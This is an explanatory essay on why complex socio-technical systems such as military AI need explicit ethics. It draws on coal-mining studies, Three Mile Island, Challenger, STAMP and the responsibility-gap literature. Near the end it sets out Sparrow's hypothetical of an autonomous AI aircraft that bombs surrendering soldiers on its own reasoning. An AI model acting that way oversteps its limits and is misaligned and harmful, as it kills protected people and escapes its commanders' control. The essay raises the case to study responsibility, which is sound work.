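# Why complex socio-technical systems need explicit ethics, and whether it can be built into military AI

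## What is a complex socio-technical system, and what would it mean to design ethics into one?

A socio-technical system consists of people, organisations, rules and technical devices that together perform a function none of them performs alone. An airline is one, because its aircraft can't carry passengers without crews, maintenance schedules, air traffic controllers and the regulations they all work under. An army is another, and armies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to how they gather information, choose targets and fire weapons. If such a system does something terrible, there may be no single person or device that caused it. This is the main reason for thinking that moral limits should be designed into the whole system, and people faced the problem long before AI.

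### The coal-mining study

In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London were looking for ways to raise the output of British industry without heavy spending. Coal was the country's chief source of power, and the newly nationalised mines were doing badly. The social scientist Eric Trist recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for the factories, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent. Trist studied the problem with Ken Bamforth, a former miner training as a researcher, and they published their findings in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting* (1951).

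Before mechanisation, a small team dug a short stretch of coal by hand, doing every part of the job together. The longwall method spread the miners along one long face and divided the work among three shifts, so nobody could see the whole task any more. One shift cut under the coal, another shovelled it onto a conveyor, and a third moved the equipment forward. *Sociotechnical Systems*, the podcast Talking About Organizations' summary of the 1951 paper, reports that poor morale, infighting and blame followed, along with a new layer of managers to coordinate what the teams had once coordinated themselves.

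Mechanisation did not have to cause the damage. Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found a new seam where the miners had revived self-managing groups at a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts with little supervision. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high, while the conventional parts of the same pit had the usual troubles. Trist concluded that the organisation of work was a choice, and that engineers who let the equipment determine it were making that choice without noticing.

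A later Tavistock study measured the difference. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same tasks. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, and management paid each group separately for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men worked as a single team, split their joint pay equally and rotated among the jobs.

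| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Working time spent off the main tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Production cycles running late | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

The way the men were paid explains this. Cuttermen on the conventional face were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the next shift to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set the roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move them. Extra work that one group had made for another took up a quarter of all the time at that face, and since management paid for it, nobody had much reason to complain.

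The comparison covers only two coal faces. The conventional face had the worse haulage system, and the composite miners had formed their own team, so they may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. The exact size of the gap therefore deserves little weight. The mechanism is harder to dismiss because the researchers could observe it directly. The men on the conventional face were no worse than their neighbours, and each did the job he was paid to do.

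Philosophers have since applied the idea beyond the workplace. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) describes such systems as made up of technologies, human agents and institutions, meaning written or customary social rules. AI adds software agents that adapt to their surroundings, and technical rules that regulate how those agents interact. The paper's example is an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Even if a programmer makes the algorithm satisfy a mathematical measure of fairness, claimants may still be treated unfairly, because their treatment also depends on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether politicians want fraudsters caught regardless of the consequences, and whether claimants can appeal.

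### What makes a system complex

McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, call a system complex when some of its behaviour is emergent, meaning that it comes from interactions among the parts and nobody could have predicted it from knowledge of the parts. A mechanical watch has hundreds of parts but is only complicated. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, is complex, and so probably is a small machine-learning program that keeps learning after release. Engineering X's *Navigating uncertainty in complex systems*, from a programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering co-founded, warns that regulators and risk managers are applying methods that used to work well to fundamentally different systems.

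The distinction shows up in how things fail. If an aircraft tyre bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized, an investigator can trace the accident to the brake. The failures of the Boeing 737 MAX were different, McDermid and colleagues argue, because the unsafe behaviour emerged from the system as a whole, pilots included. (The sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" covers failures of this interactive sort.)

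Two of their observations matter for designing ethics into a system. The first is that people draw a system's boundary in different places, and the choice is partly political. For an engineer working on an automated vehicle, the system may be a set of sensors, processors and actuators, while for a city's transport planner it includes the other traffic and the roads. A defence ministry that counts only the software as the system can find it blameless when an out-of-date map sends a missile to the wrong house. The second observation is that a measure meant to make a complex system safer can have no effect, or the opposite effect. McDermid and colleagues therefore recommend modest, continual adjustment over large changes that everyone then trusts to work. The same caution applies to moral safeguards, so there is reason to doubt any that a developer installs once and never revisits.

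### Ethics, law, safety and compliance

People who discuss "responsible" technology often conflate these four. A scenario in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, by Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, helps to distinguish them. For months, suicide attackers have been driving explosives at the gate of an urban military base in cars that look like ordinary traffic. The base commander authorises remotely activated, rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. They fire inside a fixed zone once a human guard gives the order. The street is cramped, and nobody can guarantee that the zone will be clear of other people.

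*Safety* is freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the likelihood of an injury with its severity. Keeping the guns from firing while a technician clears a jam is a matter of safety. *Law* consists of binding rules that states make and courts can apply, such as the rule that the guard may not order fire on a car he knows is carrying civilians. *Compliance* means being able to show that one has met a particular set of rules, including standards and contracts, as when the manufacturer hands over every test report its contract calls for. *Ethics* concerns what people ought to do and why, including where the law leaves them a choice. Ethical questions include how much danger the commander may impose on passers-by to spare the guards, and whether guns like these should stand on a street with ordinary traffic at all.

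Whether a system is safe, compliant, lawful or ethical are separate questions, and their answers can differ. A rifle can be safe for the soldier who carries it and still be used in a massacre. A company can comply fully with a poor standard. An attack can be lawful and still be wrong, which is why many soldiers hold themselves to more than the law demands. McDermid and colleagues reach a similar view from engineering. They think complexity always creates gaps between what people want from a system and what its makers specify and build, and that engineers should examine the legal and ethical sides of those gaps as well as the technical one.

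### Explicit ethics, and the alternative

Ethics is explicit in a system when somebody has stated the moral aim, a particular person or office answers for it, designers have turned it into requirements, and somebody checks that the system meets them. A design requirement states what a system must or must not do, specifically enough to be checked. BCS's *Five ways ethical thinking is shaping the systems around us* gives a civilian example from digital identity. The moral aim is that people should disclose no more about themselves than a transaction needs. The corresponding requirement is that the system support zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a customer prove, say, that she is over eighteen without revealing her date of birth.

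At the gate of the base, "protect bystanders" is only an aim. It becomes explicit ethics if the specification states that the guns must not fire when a sensor detects a pedestrian within a given distance of the aiming point, the base commander is responsible for that rule, and a test team tries it with dummies before installation and after every software update. The requirement still captures only part of the aim, since a sensor can miss a child behind a parked van. Heijnen and colleagues count translating values into requirements among the main challenges of design, along with deciding who should take part in it.

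The usual alternative is to rely on the decency of individuals, which armies have tried to cultivate for centuries through training, codes of honour and the example of officers. A conscientious person can notice a wrong that no specification covers. But the coal study suggests that ordinary people will make trouble for one another without much thought when pay and procedure encourage it. Even conscientious people need information to judge whether something is wrong, and complex systems can make that information hard to get. In an interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, David Short, a systems engineering consultant in the defence industry, observed that a person watching a self-learning system may find it impossible to understand how it reached a conclusion. Short still saw a place for individual responsibility, but held that trust in such systems also needs rigorous testing, regular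 audits, clear standards and regulation.

The composite miners in the coal study did better with less outside supervision, so the study does not support adding more rules. Engineering X's *Learning from failures in complex systems* distinguishes rules, which prescribe precise actions and leave little room for interpretation, from broader principles. Explicit ethics can use either. An army can state a principle, let the people on the spot decide how to apply it, and still check the results.

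### Military AI and how it comes into use

The military uses of AI include logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis, cyber operations, decision support and autonomous weapons, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Logistics software plans convoy routes or predicts which engines will need parts. Intelligence analysis software sifts through more images and intercepted messages than any staff could review.

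A decision-support system informs or recommends military decisions that a person formally makes. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), these systems are now fully integrated into armed conflicts, where staffs use them to plan attacks, find targets and assess the results. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have argued for years over its exact definition. In August 2026, the ICRC urged states to keep the definition in a UN expert group's draft report without narrowing it (ICRC, 2026).

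Recommending a target can shape an attack nearly as much as firing the weapon does, though moral attention tends to go to autonomous weapons because nobody approves their individual targets. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* warns that software which identifies, selects and nominates targets may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. It is disputed whether a person's final approval amounts to meaningful human control, which is influence informed and effective enough to support moral responsibility. Supply software can also raise ethical concerns, since the convoy it routes may be carrying shells.

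All these systems pass through a life cycle. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) list its phases, in line with a UN General Assembly resolution, as pre-design, design, development, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Typically, researchers show that a technique works, a company turns it into a product, a ministry buys the product, testers test it, and units train with it, use it and eventually retire it. The order varies. A ministry may buy something that a company first designed for civilian customers, and a system in daily use may need testing again after an update.

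Early choices limit later ones. If the ministry signs a contract that gives it no access to the training data, its testers cannot find out what the data left out. This problem will be common because, as Argüello (2026) points out, most states will buy, license and integrate advanced military AI developed by others. The blueprint for action from REAIM, a series of international summits on military AI, calls for responsible use throughout the life cycle, and REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* ties that to compliance with international law. Heijnen and colleagues describe the process as feedback loops for governance, design, development and operation, each running at its own speed, so that experience in the field can change the design and eventually the policy.

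### The basic rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to any other means of fighting. Three of its rules directly concern attacks.

- *Distinction* is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do so.
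- *Proportionality* is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- *Precautions in attack* are the practical steps that planners and commanders owe to civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

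The word "expected" means that the law judges a commander by what she could reasonably foresee when she decided, so whoever supplies her information also shapes the judgement. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) holds that all three rules presuppose context-specific judgement. It adds that a weapon whose functioning changes through learning after activation may be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful, if its user cannot understand or predict what it will do.

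Proportionality in particular has no agreed unit of measurement, so commanders cannot look up how many civilian deaths destroying a radar would justify. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that commanders must exhaust the duties of care and precaution before and during the weighing, and that a favourable estimate never excuses neglecting them. Dorsey traces the habit of quantifying such decisions from the Vietnam War to present-day AI and warns that relying heavily on computed estimates may make civilian harm seem normal.

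### One system and four people

Suppose an army fighting in a city uses a decision-support system that recommends targets. The software combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted phone signals, scores each building for the likelihood that enemy fighters are using it, and lists the highest-scoring buildings.

The *developer* is a company that trained the model on data from an earlier war and sells it to several armies. The *integrator* is a team of army engineers and contractors who fit the product into this army's procedures. They connect it to available data feeds, set the score a building needs to reach the list, and write the instructions for its use. The *operator* is an intelligence analyst who reviews each recommendation and either rejects it or passes it to the commander. The *commander* decides whether to attack. A legal adviser is available to her, but formally the decision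 is hers alone.

One morning the list includes a three-storey house. Fighters stored rockets in it two weeks ago but have since left, and four families who lost their homes have moved in. The developer's data came from a rural war with few displaced people, so the model classifies the families' phone signals as evidence that the fighters are still there. The integrator's population map is updated once a month. The operator has forty recommendations to clear before noon and sees nothing odd about this one. The commander sees a high score, a map and an estimate of few civilians nearby. Another drone pass would take twenty minutes and show washing on the roof, but the procedure makes no one responsible for ordering one.

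## Why are good engineering and good intentions not enough?

Nobody in the targeting example wanted to attack a house full of displaced families, and everyone involved did roughly what the job required. More care from any of them might have helped, and so might better software. The case for explicit ethics is that care and software will still leave something out. It has four premises:

1. Serious harm can come from interactions among the parts of a system, even when each part works roughly as intended.
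2. Nobody can foresee all of those interactions.
3. People inside the system have local reasons, such as deadlines and budgets, to accept more danger than they would if they saw the whole.
4. Design choices settle who faces the danger that remains, and many of those people never agreed to it.

If these premises are true, the people who set thresholds, schedules and budgets are already making moral choices on behalf of others, mostly without thinking of them as moral. It would follow that someone with the authority to make those choices should make them openly and answer for them. Most of the evidence comes from accidents in industry, spaceflight and nuclear operations, and it supports some premises better than others.

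### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, two pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. They supplied water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A leak of perhaps a cup of water had probably triggered a false signal that stopped them, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of Charles Perrow's work on accidents. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had closed the valves in front of them during maintenance two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights showing that the valves were closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened to release some of it, then stuck open, all within thirteen seconds of the pumps stopping. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut.

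The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the cooling water escaped, while the instruments suggested there was too much. The operators had been trained never to let the pressurizer, a tank that evens out the pressure, fill up completely. When they saw it filling, they cut back the emergency cooling, which would have been right in a different accident. More than half the core melted. The building held, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

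In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow built a general theory on this case. He sorts systems along two axes, *interaction* and *coupling*. In a system with linear interaction, such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle won't combine unexpectedly with one near the end. In a system with complex interaction, such as a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another, a fault can show up in a part that has no obvious connection with it. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order, nothing can wait and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before people can intervene.

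| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A dam can fail catastrophically, but engineers will understand what is happening. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but they rarely hurt anyone because a dean can find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision. Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where several small failures combine in a way that baffles the operators and the damage spreads faster than they can respond. "Normal" here means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may still be rare. Perrow concluded that people should abandon some systems that could kill hundreds at once, and shrink or redesign others.

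In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow added a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time to consult. Complexity calls for local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of a small, odd failure. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

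The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island gave a less fatalistic account. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier had studied a similar incident in which operators had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company in the strongest terms to send out clear instructions, but the company did not. During the accident, more than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones. The commissioners also called such an accident "eventually inevitable", but only given poor training, confusing procedures and unheeded warnings, all of which people could have corrected.

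The memo is a problem for Perrow's argument, because somebody had foreseen the crucial mistake. It is less of a problem for the argument for explicit ethics, because the warning stayed in the supplier's files and nobody was responsible for getting it to the operators.

### Too many combinations to check

Even a thorough review is unlikely to catch every dangerous interaction in advance, because components can fail together in too many combinations to check. A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs (100 × 99 ÷ 2, since the order doesn't matter) and 161,700 possible triples (100 × 99 × 98 ÷ 6). Three Mile Island involved four failures, and there are 3,921,225 possible sets of four. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about two working weeks to check the pairs, well over a year for the triples and more than thirty years for the sets of four. Real components can also fail in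 several ways and at different moments, and a software update may mean starting again.

These figures rule out only reviews that try to list every combination. Most combinations are harmless, and an engineer can often guard against a bad outcome without knowing what will cause it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give the example of lifeboats, which are useful whatever causes the ship to sink. They accuse Perrow of treating backup devices as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, separate two processes or simplify the design, and these measures are often cheaper. The targeting system could have a safeguard similar to the lifeboat. A rule requiring a fresh look at any residential building before an attack would have protected the families whether the fault lay in the map, the training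 data or the operator's workload.

Most accidents are also not interactive, or what Perrow calls system accidents. US nuclear operators filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow's estimates, as summarised by Ohio University, imply that 15 to 30 of them involved system accidents. The great majority were minor incidents or ordinary component failures. Perrow did not count the Challenger, Chernobyl, Bhopal or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because in each case designers, managers or workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. The first two premises are therefore sound but explain only a small share of the harm. To explain the rest, one has to ask why capable people leave avoidable dangers in place.

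### Can a well-run organisation escape?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations do very dangerous work every day and seldom have a disaster. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, and called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices drawn from this research, including backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, a strong safety culture, continuous training, and learning from near misses. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor may abort a landing, despite the ship's strict chain of command. If the Berkeley group was right, an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at once, and professionalism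 may be enough to keep it safe.

Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations never belonged in Perrow's dangerous category. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could easily cancel flying in bad weather. The junior sailor can also only stop a landing, not order one. That is a good design, and an army could copy it by letting any analyst take a building off a target list, but it works less well where stopping is also dangerous. In war, safety competes with speed and the mission. Dulac and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, as a sign of how combat can undermine reliable performance.

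In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other, using formerly classified archives to study how the United States had operated its nuclear forces. High-reliability theory should do well here if it does well anywhere, because everyone involved wanted to avoid an accidental war and the military could impose discipline, training and ample backup.

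Sagan found a series of close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. He set off a sabotage alarm, but at an air base in Wisconsin the war alarm sounded instead. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators picked up a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a missile attack. They reported that an attack was under way, and officers worked out what had happened only after no explosion came.

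Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of the research, he names three causes: backup devices that share hidden weaknesses, tight coupling, and members of the organisations who protect their own interests instead of learning from accidents. A defender of high reliability theory can answer that there was no accidental war and that somebody stopped the pilots. The evidence doesn't fully settle this, since a near miss can count as a failure or as a successful recovery. The Duluth case is still evidence against high reliability theory, because a safeguard caused the false alarm and the recovery depended on a man in a car. Sagan's third cause also bears directly on the third premise, because it means that people had reasons not to investigate past mistakes too closely, even where another could have destroyed the country.

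### Challenger and the pressure of the schedule

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the engineering documents and more than 9,000 pages of interviews. Her explanation is more troubling than the easy one, that managers knew the danger and gambled.

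The pressure began when NASA's leaders, seeking approval for the shuttle after the Apollo programme, persuaded Congress that it would nearly pay for itself by carrying cargo back and forth like a bus (Vaughan, 2024, *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*). The budget assumed a launch rate that NASA never achieved. Engineers had the money to redesign hardware but not the time. NASA would not consider a delay unless the data clearly showed a serious threat to the flight.

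The engineers worked carefully, arguing about risks, running tests and following a strict procedure that required consensus before a launch. But the shuttle was experimental, so they learned about many problems only by inspecting the hardware after a flight. When they found damage to the O-rings, they analysed it, judged it acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the next judgement easier. Vaughan calls this *normalization of deviance*, where people come to treat a departure from what should happen as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster. A second O-ring behind the first also made the engineers more confident, but on the last flight the failure of the first led to the failure of the second.

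This is the best evidence for the third premise, and it is more worrying than a case of deliberate wrongdoing because the people Vaughan describes felt a personal moral obligation to keep their crews safe. Their sense of what was safe shifted gradually, and a bargain made years earlier kept pushing it in one direction.

But pressure doesn't always lead to accidents. Vaughan compares NASA with air traffic control, which Congress also underfunded for decades and which has mostly stayed safe. Controllers handle standard aircraft and work within tight, well-tested boundaries, whereas NASA was flying an experimental vehicle. The two organisations differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what kept air traffic control safe. A new military AI system looks more like the shuttle, because developers keep updating it and units first test it properly in use.

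### Safety as a control problem

The engineer Nancy Leveson accepts much of this but not Perrow's pessimism. In her model, STAMP, safety is a matter of control, and an accident happens when nobody and nothing enforces the limits that keep a system out of danger. Dulac and colleagues set out the model's three main ideas.

A *constraint* is a limit on behaviour, such as the requirement that pilots must always be able to identify the nationality of other aircraft in the area. A *control structure* is the hierarchy that enforces the constraints, running from legislators and regulators through managers to operators and machines. Orders and rules pass down the hierarchy, and information passes back up. A *process model* is each human or automatic controller's picture of what it controls. If the picture is wrong, a controller can act correctly according to it and still cause a disaster.

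The loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 shows how a system can fail even when its parts work as designed. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a spurious signal. The programmers had been told that this signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have saved the lander, which is why Leveson insists that reliability and safety are different things.

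The same analysis applies to a town's water system. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The provincial government had earlier closed its water-testing laboratory, and private companies took over the work. The law did not require them to report bacteria to the responsible ministries. Every official still had the authority to act, but they no longer received the information that would have prompted them to. Leveson and her co-authors ask why people made mistakes and how to repair the structure, rather than who was to blame.

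They also explain why control weakens even when nobody decides to weaken it. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's success in meeting launch targets raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch. Cuts to safety work caused no accident for a while, so they seemed harmless, which made further cuts easier to defend. One remedy is for an outside body to enforce safety standards, so that a manager who is behind schedule can't relax them.

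The targeting system has the same weakness as Walkerton. Nobody had the job of telling the commander that the map was a month old. Leveson's method would find this gap, probably sooner than philosophers would. That raises doubt about whether such systems need explicit ethics.

### Why call it ethics?

A sceptic can accept everything so far and say that it supports better safety engineering. Nuclear operators needed a clearer control panel, and Walkerton needed a reporting rule. On this view, moral language adds nothing to either fix and may distract people from the technical work.

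For many accidents, good engineering and good intentions are enough, because everyone agrees on what to avoid and the remaining problem is how to avoid it. But an engineer can't write a safety constraint until somebody has said which losses it must prevent, and for a weapon that is already a moral question. Unlike a reactor, a missile can kill people while working perfectly, and whether their deaths count as a loss depends on who they were and why they died.

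Civilian industries also have to decide which losses count. Perrow reports that American petrochemical companies gave their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. A company could improve its record by moving the danger to people it didn't count. Similarly, an army that records only the civilian deaths it has investigated can lower its count by investigating fewer.

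An organization may also neglect safety when others bear the losses. Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that discovered it could earn more by trading currencies with its premiums than by preventing claims. It hired more traders, cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged those who remained to sign up risky buildings. The company profited while the public had more fires and explosions.

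Thresholds in software can distribute danger just as effectively. Suppose that at one setting the targeting system lists 100 buildings, of which 90 contain fighters and 10 contain only civilians. At a stricter setting it lists 60, of which 58 contain fighters and 2 contain only civilians. The stricter setting keeps eight civilian buildings off the list, but it also leaves out 32 that contain fighters, who may go on to kill the army's soldiers. Engineers can measure all of these numbers, and a better model would improve the trade-off. But they can't determine by measurement how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and the law of proportionality sets no fixed ratio. In the example, the integrator chose the setting, perhaps to keep the list short enough for the staff to handle.

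The remaining question is who may accept a risk for others. Perrow sorted the victims of accidents into four groups. Operators know something of the danger and are paid to face it. Users, such as passengers, have some choice. Bystanders have little, and future generations have none and may get no benefit either. Perrow thought the risks to operators might be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations least of all. The families in the house are bystanders. They can't consent to the threshold, and the army that chose it gains from a longer list, so something has to substitute for their consent. A public rule, an official who must justify the setting, or a reviewer from outside the chain of command could partly do this, but a more accurate sensor could not.

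Leveson's side of the debate largely concedes the point. Dulac and colleagues write that decisions about acceptable risk go beyond engineering, and borrow the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for questions that scientists can inform but can't answer. If good safety engineers already consult the public about such questions, as a sceptic might say, they are practising explicit ethics under another name. The problem arises when a contractor takes its list of unacceptable losses from a customer who will never live near the system.

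### Safeguards that backfire

An organisation should not necessarily add a rule or a checkpoint for every moral worry, because safety measures can themselves contribute to accidents. In 1966, part of the core melted at the Fermi reactor in Michigan because a piece of zirconium had broken loose and blocked the coolant. The piece was a safety device that an advisory committee had insisted on, and it did not appear on the blueprints. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

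Backups can also fail together. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Sagan has also pointed out that people relax when they think somebody else is checking, and that managers use the extra margin to run the system harder. If a second analyst checked the target list, each analyst might rely on the other, and the headquarters might raise the morning's quota from forty recommendations to sixty because two people now look at every one.

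Sagan and Bunn disagree about how far to take this argument. Sagan applied it to guards at nuclear plants. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that it shows only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Bunn's logic is right, since a safeguard that can backfire may still be worth having, but somebody has to check whether it works.

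Written ethics can reassure people without changing what an organisation does. The sociologist Lee Clarke studied "fantasy documents", such as plans for evacuating Long Island after a reactor meltdown or protecting Americans in an all-out nuclear war. The organisations that wrote them had no relevant experience, so they extrapolated from small incidents, and the resulting plans reassured regulators and the public. An army's statement of AI principles could easily become a fantasy document if nobody has the power to stop a system that violates it.

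The argument also does not show that every military AI system will eventually have a normal accident. The targeting system in the example is complex but loosely coupled, because the commander can wait twenty minutes for another drone pass. She would lose that option if the army promised its troops a strike within five minutes of every detection. That promise would make the system more tightly coupled without changing any of its components, and a planner might see it only as an improvement in speed.

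## Who is responsible when many people and machines together cause harm?

If the commander in the targeting example attacks the house, the survivors will want to know who is to blame. She is the obvious candidate because the decision was formally hers, but she relied on a score from another company's model and on a map that someone else had failed to update. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone fully deserves the blame in a case like this, and about whether an army may use a weapon when there could be nobody to blame for the harm it causes.

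### What blame requires

Blame usually depends on four conditions, which in outline go back to Aristotle. The person must have helped to cause the harm and had some control over what happened. She must have known the important facts, or it must be the case that she should have known them. She must also have acted freely, with a real alternative.

All four conditions are weaker in a large system. The developer controlled how the model learned but not where the army used it. Knowledge of the danger was divided. The developer knew that the data came from a rural war and the integrators knew the age of the map, but neither fact reached the commander. The operator was free to reject the recommendation, but an analyst who questions every recommendation won't clear forty by noon and may lose the job. Causation is the strongest condition here, because a different decision by any of the four parties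 would probably have saved the families. In other accidents several faults overlap, so everyone involved can truthfully say that the harm would have happened even without their own mistake.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. Leaders who publicly take full responsibility seldom suffer for it, as Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats its members as all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

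Thompson prefers to describe the harm more narrowly. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. No individual caused the whole disaster, but particular supervisors ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail. This approach also weakens the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the exact shortcut a drilling crew would take, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. By the same reasoning, the integrators of the targeting system can't excuse themselves by saying they had never heard of these four families, because people flee their homes in every city war and a monthly map will miss them.

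The blame individuals deserve may still add up to less than the damage, as Thompson grants. Braham and van Hees distinguish a *responsibility void*, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from *fragmented responsibility*, where different people are responsible for different features of it. The house looks like a case of fragmented responsibility, with the integrators responsible for the stale map and the commander for not waiting twenty minutes. More generally, Braham and van Hees (2009) write in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that no individual is responsible.

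### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines, unlike ordinary ones, can cause harm for which no one is responsible. Ordinarily, the operating manual divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator accepts responsibility by using it as described, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything else. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

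No manufacturer can write such a manual for a machine that keeps changing its own behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift that learns from a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and couldn't have predicted it, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Programmers once wrote every line and could find any mistake, but people who train a neural network can discover what it has learned only by testing it. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society is left with harms that nobody had enough control over to deserve blame.

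Someone may still be responsible for the harm, even though the loss of control is real. People often answer for statistical risks. A hospital that buys a machine known to miss one tumour in ten can't predict which patients' tumours it will miss, but may well be at fault for buying it. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's errors because it can't rule out any particular error, but half concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. Matthias first treated the gap as a philosophical problem, but later proposed a political remedy, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

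### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not malfunctioned. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow concludes that no army should use such a weapon:

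1. A war can be just only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise an army treats its enemies like vermin, and nobody can prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers can't justly answer for this attack. They may have warned the army that the weapon could pick wrong targets, and a weapon that learns from experience will make choices they neither controlled nor predicted.
3. The commander can't either. Officers answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose where to land. The more a weapon really chooses its targets, the less its commander controls whom it kills.
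4. Nor can the machine. Holding it responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that they would take seriously.
5. So nobody can justly answer for the attack, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

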